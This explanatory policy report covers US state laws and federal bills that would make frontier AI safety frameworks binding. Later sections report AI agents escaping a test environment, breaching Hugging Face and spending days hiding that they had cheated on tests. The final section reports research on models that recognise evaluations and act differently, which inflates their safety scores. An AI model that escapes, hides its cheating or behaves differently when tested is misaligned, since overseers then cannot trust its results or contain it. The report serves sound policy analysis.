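# Federal and State Proposals to Make AI Safety Principles Binding in the United States

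## What are governments trying to make binding?

Frontier AI safety regulation in the United States consists of the state laws, federal bills and executive actions that address developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Much of its content comes from documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies wrote on how they test their models, guard them and respond when something goes wrong. In most states, no AI law yet stops a company from departing from its own document. Since 2023, the White House, Congress and several state legislatures have tried to turn parts of these documents into legal duties. Three states have done so, but Congress has not.

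### From a statement of values to a statute

A safety principle is a general statement of what a careful developer does. For example, a developer should test a model for dangerous capabilities before release, such as the ability to help an amateur produce a pathogen. It should protect the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to inputs, because anyone who steals a copy of them has the model. It should also report serious incidents to someone outside the company.

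Safety principles commit a company to very little when they appear in a statement of values. "We take security seriously," for example, doesn't specify a threat or a safeguard. Seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) went somewhat further in voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023. They promised to have models tested before release by both their own staff and outsiders, and to invest in protecting unreleased model weights, including from insiders. They promised less about incidents, mainly to share information about risks with one another and with governments.

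A safety framework is more specific. It is a developer's written account of how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. It sets out which capabilities worry the company, what test result counts as dangerous, and what the company will do when a model reaches it. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. More companies promised to write one in the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts twenty leading companies among the signatories.

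California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), turned a voluntary industry practice into a legal duty. The legislature found that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The act therefore requires large developers to publish and follow a framework on ten topics, including how they test for capabilities that could lead to catastrophe and how they secure unreleased weights against insiders and outsiders. The clause on weights stays close to the 2023 White House promise. The duty to report incidents goes well beyond that promise because developers must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

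Developers face a modest demand, which a California State Assembly analysis described as explaining "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says much of the act codifies what major companies already claim to do. CSIS found the same pattern across the states. Bills close to industry practice became law, while the most demanding bill, California's SB 1047, was vetoed. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Staying close to industry practice made the laws easier to pass. It also means that when a state enforces a company's framework, it is largely enforcing a standard the company set for itself.

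### The terms

California, New York and Illinois share one definition of a *frontier model*: a foundation model (a model with broad training data, general output and many possible uses) whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. This is a total, which a machine performing a billion billion operations per second would need a little over three years to reach. California's count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages. The threshold dates from an executive order President Biden signed in 2023. It serves as a proxy for danger because a developer can estimate how much computing training will require before a model exists, when nobody can yet measure the model's danger. California's legislature acknowledged that smaller models might one day pose catastrophic risks too, and told the state's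 Department of Technology to review the definitions every year.

A *frontier developer* is a company or other body that has trained such a model or begun to. Large frontier developers, which the three states define as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates, have extra duties. Brookings estimated that California's law covers roughly five to eight companies. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a guide to the New York statute by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that companies that only use, license, host or build on models do not count as frontier developers. For example, a bank is not a frontier developer if it only builds a customer-service assistant on another company's model.

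Federal drafters define a large AI developer differently from California. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House with four colleagues in July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that a large developer under the bill would be one with revenue above $50 million that had also spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A well-funded laboratory with relatively low revenue could therefore fall outside California's heavier tier but inside the federal one.

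*Catastrophic risk* has a narrower meaning in these texts than in ordinary speech. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

- the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
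- the model, without meaningful human supervision, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model escapes the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes harm from information that anyone could find elsewhere and harm from lawful federal government activity. Because it requires a "single incident," ten thousand separate frauds that together cost $2 billion would seem to fall outside it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, in a comparison with the state laws, pointed out that an earlier federal draft of June 2026 left those words out. The July bill restored them.

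A *critical safety incident* is an event that a developer must report. The state laws list four kinds: unauthorized access to model weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized; loss of control over a model that causes death or injury; and a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A foreign intelligence service could therefore copy a model's weights, and the developer would not have to report it under the first category unless death or bodily injury resulted. Trahan's summary of the July bill does not include this condition for theft.

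A *transparency report* accompanies the release of a model and states, among other things, the model's intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also include a summary of its risk assessments.

### Developing a model and using one

All of these terms concern how companies build, test and release frontier models, but most AI legislation covers other subjects. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) separates state bills on frontier models from those on companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decision-making. These categories also differ in whom they bind. A rule on AI in hiring addresses unfair rejections and binds the employer who screens applicants, whatever the size of the model behind the software. A rule on chatbots for children binds whoever offers the chatbot. A frontier safety law binds the company that trained the model, often before any customer has used it.

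Drafters in Congress use the distinction between developing AI and using it to decide which state laws a federal act would displace. The FRONTIER Act would leave in place state laws on the use and deployment of AI, laws that protect minors, and states' own purchasing rules. The June draft, also by Obernolte and Trahan, targeted only state laws that specifically regulate model development (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). But the Future of Privacy Forum notes that if a state told chatbot companies to change how they train a model so that it treats teenagers differently, it would be hard to tell whether that law governed development or use.

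### Who can bind a developer

Congress has the widest reach because a federal statute applies in every state. A statute can also create an office to supervise developers and impose penalties. Since members of Congress cannot rewrite a statute each time the technology changes, they often let an agency fill in the details by rule. Agency rules also bind companies, but only within the power the statute grants. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, after public notice and comment.

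State legislatures can do the same for companies that do business in their state, unless federal law displaces theirs. New York's act covers developers that make their models available in the state, and it lets the Department of Financial Services adopt further rules as needed. The department has supervised banks' cybersecurity for years. California did not give its Office of Emergency Services a similar general power, so substantial changes there must go through the legislature.

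Courts bind developers differently, after harm has occurred. Someone injured by an AI system can sue for damages, and the court decides whether the developer breached its duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. No legislature has to act first, but someone must have been injured and be able to prove the cause, and the judgment directly binds only the parties to the case. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that a House Democrat floated a draft in early October 2026 that would make such suits against AI developers easier. The new state statutes, by contrast, tend not to expand private lawsuits. Illinois, for example, left enforcement to its attorney general and gave private citizens no right to sue under its act.

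Presidents have mostly used executive orders, which by themselves are a weak way to make AI safety principles binding. An executive order is an instruction to the officials who work under the president. A president can use one to direct what an agency studies, whom it hires or which lawsuits it brings, but can command a private company only where the Constitution or an act of Congress gives the president that power. The Supreme Court set this limit in 1952, when it struck down President Truman's order to seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War.

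President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, mostly assigned work to federal agencies. It also used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require developers to report on very large training runs and on safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic had restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, the director of the Trump administration's National Economic Council, spoke publicly of an order that would allow such models to be released only after they had been "proven safe." The order issued in June created only a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government early access, according to CSIS. Testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing and standards body, is also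 voluntary, and five developers have signed agreements. On June 12, however, the government issued a binding export-control directive that blocked access to Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, for anyone who was not a US citizen. Officials could do this because Congress had long before given the executive branch authority over exports of sensitive technology, but no comparable statute covers safety testing.

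### Events from 2023 to November 2026

- July 21, 2023: Seven AI companies make voluntary safety commitments at the White House.
- October 30, 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI risks.
- May 2024: Leading developers sign the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments.
- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047.
- January 20, 2025: President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
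- July 2025: The Senate votes 99–1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.
- September 29, 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, the first state frontier safety law.
- December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signs the RAISE Act, short for Responsible AI Safety and Education.
- December 2025: Trump orders federal officials to challenge state AI laws in court.
- March 2026: The White House asks Congress for a light national AI law that would displace state laws.
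- March 27, 2026: Hochul signs amendments that bring the RAISE Act close to SB 53.
- April 2026: Anthropic restricts the release of Mythos.
- Early June 2026: The White House issues its order on voluntary early access to new models.
- June 4, 2026: Obernolte and Trahan's discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, becomes public.
- June 12, 2026: The export-control directive on Mythos and Fable takes effect.
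- July 6, 2026: Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signs SB 315.
- July 23, 2026: Obernolte, Trahan and colleagues introduce the FRONTIER Act.
- Early October 2026: The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee presents a framework on catastrophic AI risks.
- November 19, 2026: Trahan publishes a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act.
- November 19, 2026: Three House members release an outline of a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act.

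### Where things stand

Illinois has become the third state with a frontier AI safety law, after California and New York (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Skadden, 2026). Only California's is in force so far, since January 2026. New York's amended act and the Illinois act both take effect on January 1, 2027, but the Illinois framework and audit requirements start a year later, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm argues that the three laws already amount to a national standard in practice, because developers release the same models everywhere. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 percent of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026). That estimate is rough, and lawmakers have an interest in the law's reach, but the firm's argument doesn't depend on the exact figure. Michigan and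 Massachusetts were discussing similar bills in June.

Congress has advanced AI bills but has not passed one that makes safety principles binding. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) counted eleven that had cleared committee by mid-September, none of which had reached the House floor. The day before that count, a bipartisan group urged House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). Although they are called acts, the November proposals are at an early stage. Trahan's updated FRONTIER Act was released as a summary with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is an outline, and one of its sponsors, Don Beyer of Virginia, said they were still seeking input on the wording (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For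 Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

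## Why not rely on voluntary commitments?

Until Congress passes a law, efforts to limit catastrophic risk will continue to rely heavily on developers' own promises. The case for binding rules therefore depends partly on how well companies have kept those promises and what they do when keeping them goes against their interests.

### Scores and disputed cases

Sixteen companies eventually signed the White House's 2023 voluntary commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores all sixteen on 30 yes-or-no questions drawn from the eight commitments, such as whether a company runs a program to detect insider threats. The scores are based on what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. Companies did worst on protecting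 model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

The study shows that outsiders could confirm only about half of what the companies had promised, and the White House had created no mechanism to check the rest. The figures don't measure how many promises the companies broke. A zero means only that the researchers found no sufficient public evidence, and apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish any. A company may also have good security reasons to say little about how it guards its weights.

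The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives more recent grades, from July. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies, using 37 indicators and evidence up to June 3. Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The experts graded companies against their own view of good practice, which is often stricter than anything a company promised, and the institute could not verify what companies reported about themselves. The institute also has a stake in the debate, since it and Encode, an advocacy group whose president sat on the panel, later signed a letter asking the Senate for binding rules.

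Scores like these are weak evidence of what a company will do when a promise would block a release. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* collects such cases from the Midas Project, a watchdog group. In the clearest one, xAI had said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. One week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time on the test, and argued that the limit didn't apply to coding models. A later xAI model lied 49 percent of the time.

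In other cases, the dispute is over what a commitment requires. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "high" for cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against a model with that rating pursuing unintended goals, and that OpenAI had broken California law by releasing the model without them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI believes it complied with the law. No outside body was responsible for deciding what the framework required before the release.

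### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it. Under Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, if a model reached a certain capability, such as giving substantial help with biological weapons, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards in place or stop developing and deploying the model until it did. Version 3.0 of the policy, released on February 24, 2026, no longer contains the promise to stop.

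Anthropic (2026) attributed the change partly to the difficulty of measuring risk. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing didn't prove that the risk was high, and a longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive. More powerful models are available by the time such studies end. The company also cited slow government action and a political climate hostile to regulation. Finally, it argued that one company might be unable to build the safeguards that the most capable models would need. The research organization RAND has judged security against the best-equipped state hackers "currently not possible."

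Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of the company's policy, said the old version put Anthropic under heavy pressure to find that its models lacked dangerous capabilities, because finding them could force a ruinous slowdown. He does not believe the company gave in to it. But any law that attached a burdensome duty to a developer's own test results would create the same pressure.

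Williams and Freund argue in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic gave up less than the headlines suggested when it dropped its promise to pause. A footnote in the old policy had already let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent ones, and Williams and Freund had thought a pause unlikely in any case. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering some models it uses only internally. The two concluded that openly dropping the promise was better than keeping one the company would not follow.

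However, Anthropic downgraded protecting model weights against state-level thieves from a commitment to a recommendation for the whole industry, and it still largely judges its own progress. Williams and Freund also worried that other companies would weaken their promises without offering more transparency in return. The Future of Life Institute's index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided pledges to pause by July, but it did not establish that they were following Anthropic.

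California's law, SB 53, did not prevent any of this. Gallagher notes that just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate and much less detailed document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with it. By that account, the state could never enforce the detailed policy that contained the pause commitment.

Nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the time would go mainly to better security and alignment and that no incident had prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A company may therefore restrain itself without a formal promise, but nothing obliges Anthropic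 to do so again.

### Mythos and the summer of 2026

Arguments about company frameworks had little effect on federal politics until April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, which had found security flaws in nearly every major operating system and web browser. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) describes a sharp turn in the Trump administration, which had spent months dismissing such risks. Officials began to talk about balancing innovation with safety, and the White House set up its voluntary testing program. In Congress, Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democratic partner for a bill that would displace state AI laws, and Trahan wrote that Mythos persuaded her to support one.

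Mythos is mixed evidence against voluntary measures. Anthropic restricted the model on its own initiative, which is how a voluntary system should work. But when officials became worried about Fable, which Anthropic had already released to the public, they had no procedure designed for such a case. The June export-control directive in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable from everyone. Bullock argues that the government was caught by surprise and gave the company no due process.

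Over the summer, models caused harm before any release. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been measuring the models' hacking ability with their safeguards reduced, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Chris Painter, president of the evaluation nonprofit METR, later told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) and that roughly 700 took part in the breach. He also testified that agents had cheated on the tests and spent days trying to hide it. That month, Anthropic also disclosed breaches during its own security tests. Its agents reportedly got into three companies, according to Stanciuc's *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*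 (2026), which also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI had switched off monitoring during some earlier tests.

Congress reacted quickly, at least in words:

- On July 23, House members unveiled a "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).
- On August 10, House Democrats sent letters with 51 signatures between them, asking OpenAI and Anthropic how their agents had escaped.
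- In September, senators of both parties sent OpenAI their own questions (ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026)).
- On September 16, seven Democrats and three Republicans in the House called the incidents "warning shots" and asked their leaders to move legislation.
- On September 30, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*.

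Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day as the "kill switch" bill, but their June draft predated the breach. Mythos had helped prompt the bill, and the incidents added urgency.

The incidents don't cleanly test voluntary rules against binding ones, because SB 53 had been in force for more than six months and its duty to publish and follow a framework didn't stop OpenAI's agents. They do show that rules concerned only with public release would miss some of the danger, since the harm happened while a company was testing. OpenAI's record on openness is uneven. It disclosed the breach itself, and Hugging Face's chief executive praised its cooperation, but Forlini (2026) reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* that other AI executives were demanding more detail within days.

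### Why a careful company might want a rule

Two developers might each be willing to spend three extra months on safety tests if the other did the same. If only one does, it launches late and loses customers to its rival. Each therefore has a reason to skip the tests, even though both would accept a rule that bound them equally. Ratings and public pressure can reduce the disadvantage of testing alone, but they don't remove it.

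The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single developer can slow down without regulation, Semafor reported. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause, but only if competitors in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the essay announcing the delay also proposed principles for legislation, including mandatory risk assessment, outside testing and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

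A common rule would also make test results comparable. Companies now use different definitions of danger, so one might halt a model that another would release. Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, compares this with American banking before the 2008 crisis, when banks chose the scenarios for their own stress tests. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Federal Reserve set standard scenarios for them.

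The argument has limits, because a company can blame its rivals for almost any step it would rather not take. Competition explains a refusal to pause better than it explains a failure to publish a document. Williams and Freund pointed out in March that, by its own logic, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation. The company has since done more. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for mandatory outside testing, and Anthropic promised substantial money to support its legislative proposals.

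The harder objection is that an American rule cannot bind every competitor. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said at the September hearing. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China, which tightly restricts the internet and social media, would let autonomous AI agents operate freely. Neither senator established how much delay the United States could tolerate. But a rule that adds weeks of testing is much easier to defend against Ernst's objection than one that stops development.

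### What voluntary measures achieved

AI companies had voluntary frameworks two years before any state required one. Anthropic says its voluntary policy led it to build filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, which it activated in May 2025. Voluntary agreements also gave CAISI's testers access to models without an act of Congress.

Companies can also revise their rules quickly. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions between April and July, when Congress passed no frontier safety law. Amodei argues that detailed laws written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the most important risks. But the freedom to revise its own rules also allowed Anthropic to remove its pause commitment without anyone else's consent.

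Legislators also drew on the frameworks, both in California and at the federal level, where Bullock found that parts of the June draft copied California's SB 53 almost word for word. SB 53 kept a weakness of the frameworks, because a developer can comply with a document that says very little, as Bullock says xAI does with its bare-bones framework.

### The September letter to the Senate

On September 16, twenty organizations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies as well as AI safety groups. They asked for enforceable safety standards set by government, mandatory independent evaluations and audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed.

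The letter is partly right about secrecy. It says that neither the public nor lawmakers have any meaningful insight into what unreleased models can do or whether companies keep their commitments. That overstates the problem, since OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed their incidents in July and both publish test results, but the companies largely chose what to reveal. California's reporting duty might not have covered the Hugging Face breach. Nobody reported deaths or injuries, so the duty would probably have depended on whether the agents' attempts to hide their cheating met the law's narrow test for deceiving a developer.

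The record is good evidence that government should set the standards. Four leading developers weakened or voided their pledges to pause, and xAI explained away a numerical limit within a week. It is less clear what the standards should require. A regulator would face the same inconclusive biology tests as Anthropic, and a fixed score can tempt developers to aim just below it. Duties to secure model weights, monitor test environments and report escapes would be easier to write because they don't depend on measuring how dangerous a model is.

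Independent evaluation would address the conflict of interest that Karnofsky described and let an outsider judge disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. The letter is right to ask for evaluation of AI development as well as finished models, because a check just before public release would have come too late for Hugging Face. But Gallagher warns that an auditor who checks a company against a weak framework will probably report no problems, so mandatory audits would achieve little without the standards the letter also demands.

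The broken and weakened promises support binding rules, but they are much weaker evidence for the letter's final demand, a federal floor. A strong federal law could impose binding rules whether or not states were free to go further. The best evidence in this record for keeping state powers is that three states acted while Congress did not.

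## How does a principle become an enforceable duty?

Almost every AI developer would accept the principle "do not release a model that gives real help in making a biological weapon." But a prosecutor could hardly enforce it, because it doesn't define "real help" or specify who decides whether a model provides it. Legislators have six main techniques for turning such a principle into a duty. The table applies each one to this example, roughly in order from least to most demanding.

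| Technique | What the developer must do | What an enforcer must prove | How a developer could comply and miss the aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish how it tests models for help with biological weapons | The developer published nothing, or something materially false | Give an honest account of a feeble test |
| Following a published framework | Write a safety framework and keep to it | The developer broke a commitment in its framework | Write commitments too vague to break |
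| Minimum content | Include the tests, danger thresholds and responses that government requires | A required element is missing or inadequate | Include every element, but set a threshold no model will reach |
| Safety outcome | Release only models whose help stays below a set level | The model exceeds that level | Release a model that passes the official test but gives more help in ordinary use |
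| Duty of care | Take reasonable steps against foreseeable misuse | A reasonable developer would have done more and, in a damages suit, the failure caused harm | Collect reassuring expert opinions without looking hard for the danger |
| Prior approval | Get official permission before training or release | The developer went ahead without permission or broke its conditions | Get approval for one version, then make it more capable |

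The order is rough because a duty of care requires only reasonable steps, whereas a developer can take every reasonable step and still violate an outcome rule. But an outcome rule covers only dangers for which someone has set a threshold, while a duty of care covers any danger the developer should have foreseen. Legislators can also combine techniques, as California did with disclosure and published frameworks.

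### When developers write their own rules

The simplest disclosure duty is easy to enforce because an official only has to check that the report exists. Proving that a report is false takes more work. California's law, in AGORA's copy, excuses a false statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. Developers may also redact details to protect public safety, and they could easily apply this to the results of biological tests. A company could comply in full by giving its model one crude virology test and reporting that accurately. Disclosure would change that company's behavior only if customers, investors or voters read the report and objected.

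A duty to follow a published framework gives the state specific commitments to enforce. If a developer commits in its framework to withholding any model that helps novices make a known pathogen, and then releases one, the state can penalize it for breaking that commitment. Legislators don't need to know how to test for such help, and the developer can revise its methods as the science improves. Anthropic, which supported California's law, argued in December 2025 that it would also stop companies from "quietly" abandoning their commitments as competition grew.

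Penalties for broken promises give companies a reason to make vague ones. A developer that promises a trial with 100 novices breaks that promise if it recruits only 60, but almost any testing could satisfy a promise of "appropriate evaluation."

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows how much vague wording can help a company. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI read the requirement for extra safeguards as depending on whether a model could work on its own for long periods, but had no definitive way to measure this. The company relied instead on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. California would have had to prove what an ambiguous sentence meant and that the model had an ability nobody could measure directly.

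OpenAI itself decides whether its models have reached the "critical" level of cyber capability, and clearer wording would not have changed that. In July, critics argued that the models behind the Hugging Face breach met OpenAI's own definition of that level. A lawyer quoted by Fortune (2026) said the company's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards at that level before development can continue.

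On May 28, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, which it designates as its framework under California's act. OpenAI (2026) described the new document as focused on specific regulatory obligations. It said the older Preparedness Framework would remain the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond current law.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is fairly specific about what a dangerous model can do, but much less specific about what OpenAI will do in response. A model reaches the second of three tiers for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a tier partly by "holistic judgment." It undertakes not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels,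 but the framework doesn't tie any particular safeguard to a tier. The February dispute was about a promise in the Preparedness Framework to apply particular safeguards at a given tier.

OpenAI may have had reasons other than escaping penalties for writing the new document. The document also has to satisfy European rules, and a company has a good reason to keep ambitious goals out of a legal text, because it might stop setting them if every missed goal could bring a fine. Anthropic had already separated its legal framework from its voluntary policy in the same way. California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk might still cover lies about a voluntary policy, but it would not stop a company from changing the policy.

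The objection is largely right even on that charitable reading. When two leading developers faced a duty to follow their frameworks, both kept their more ambitious commitments in a document that the duty doesn't cover.

### Minimum content

The usual answer is that government can decide what a developer's safety framework must contain. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), sets out one version. For each major risk, a developer would have to explain its tests and why they are sufficient. It would also have to state its danger thresholds in terms of model behavior or test results, and say when it would notify federal authorities.

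Under such a rule, OpenAI could not rely on holistic judgment alone. It might have to commit in writing to withholding a model if more than one novice in twenty uses it to produce a workable plan for growing a listed virus. Officials could then check whether the company followed its threshold and, separately, whether the threshold was strict enough. ARI would let approved private bodies help with the first check but reserve the second for government. New federal standards could not give the public a lower safety margin than the old ones.

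Europe offers some evidence that requiring developers to cover specific risks works. OpenAI dropped manipulation from the risks in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, as Marchetti noted in *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations*. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to address harmful manipulation, and the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI also uses to meet that code, covers it. The code brought manipulation back into a company document, but OpenAI calls its approach to the risk exploratory and sets no tiers or threshold for it.

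Ayobami would go further and give every developer the same thresholds. Meta's framework reserved its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, so a company could nearly always argue that an attacker had another way. Ayobami would replace such phrases with lists of tasks that place a model at a given level, and attach fixed consequences to each level. At the third of four levels, for example, a developer could not release the model until safeguards had reduced the risk to medium.

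This would leave much less room for interpretation, but Ayobami's scale also counts any unlisted task of "equal complexity," and companies would argue about what is equal. Required content can only be as precise as the available measurements of danger, which are poor for biological weapons.

### What a safety test can prove

An outcome rule skips the paperwork and sets a limit on danger itself. In the biological example, the natural measure is *uplift*, the difference a model makes to an attacker's chance of success:

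uplift = chance of success with the model − chance of success without it

Suppose 2 novices in 100 would succeed without the model and 5 in 100 with it. The uplift is three percentage points, which makes success two and a half times as likely. The model would comply with a law that forbade an increase of more than five points but violate one that forbade doubling the chance of success.

Lawmakers would also have to define "without the model," and testers already disagree about that. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) uses other publicly available research and tools. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam with Kimi K3, a Chinese rival.

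Comparing a model's risk with that of rival models makes sense, because withholding a model achieves little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But each release then raises the baseline for the next, and small increases in danger could add up to a large one for which no developer is held responsible. California's definition of catastrophic risk partly rules out this comparison, because its exception for publicly available information doesn't cover information available only from other foundation models.

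Whatever the baseline, nobody can ethically run the real experiment, so testers use substitutes. In the Beam trial, a small number of people without laboratory access tried to plan the reconstruction of a virus. The report concluded that neither model gave novices material help, despite the small sample and one extreme result. Such a trial is weak evidence that the models don't help. If ten novices all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence. Ruling out a success rate above 1 percent would require about 300 novices to all fail.

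Written tests can also exaggerate the danger. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a large gap between using AI to design a biological threat and making one, which it attributes to laboratory skills that people usually learn over years of practice. Few public studies have measured whether AI closes that gap.

The answer also depends on who is using the model. Lone attackers mainly gain information, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), while organized groups can turn the same information into a working operation. Even a small improvement could greatly help a state with specialists and advanced laboratories. A legal limit on uplift to novices would not address uplift to organized groups or states.

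### Models that recognize a test

Another difficulty is that a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked twelve models which of 746 transcripts came from safety and capability tests and which came from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like between 76 and 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were each better at this than their predecessors.

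Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their results don't show how often models notice a test unprompted or act on it. Other research suggests that some do. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that remarked on being tested also refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. It also cites experiments in which altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed how readily the model complied with harmful requests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often said it was being tested.

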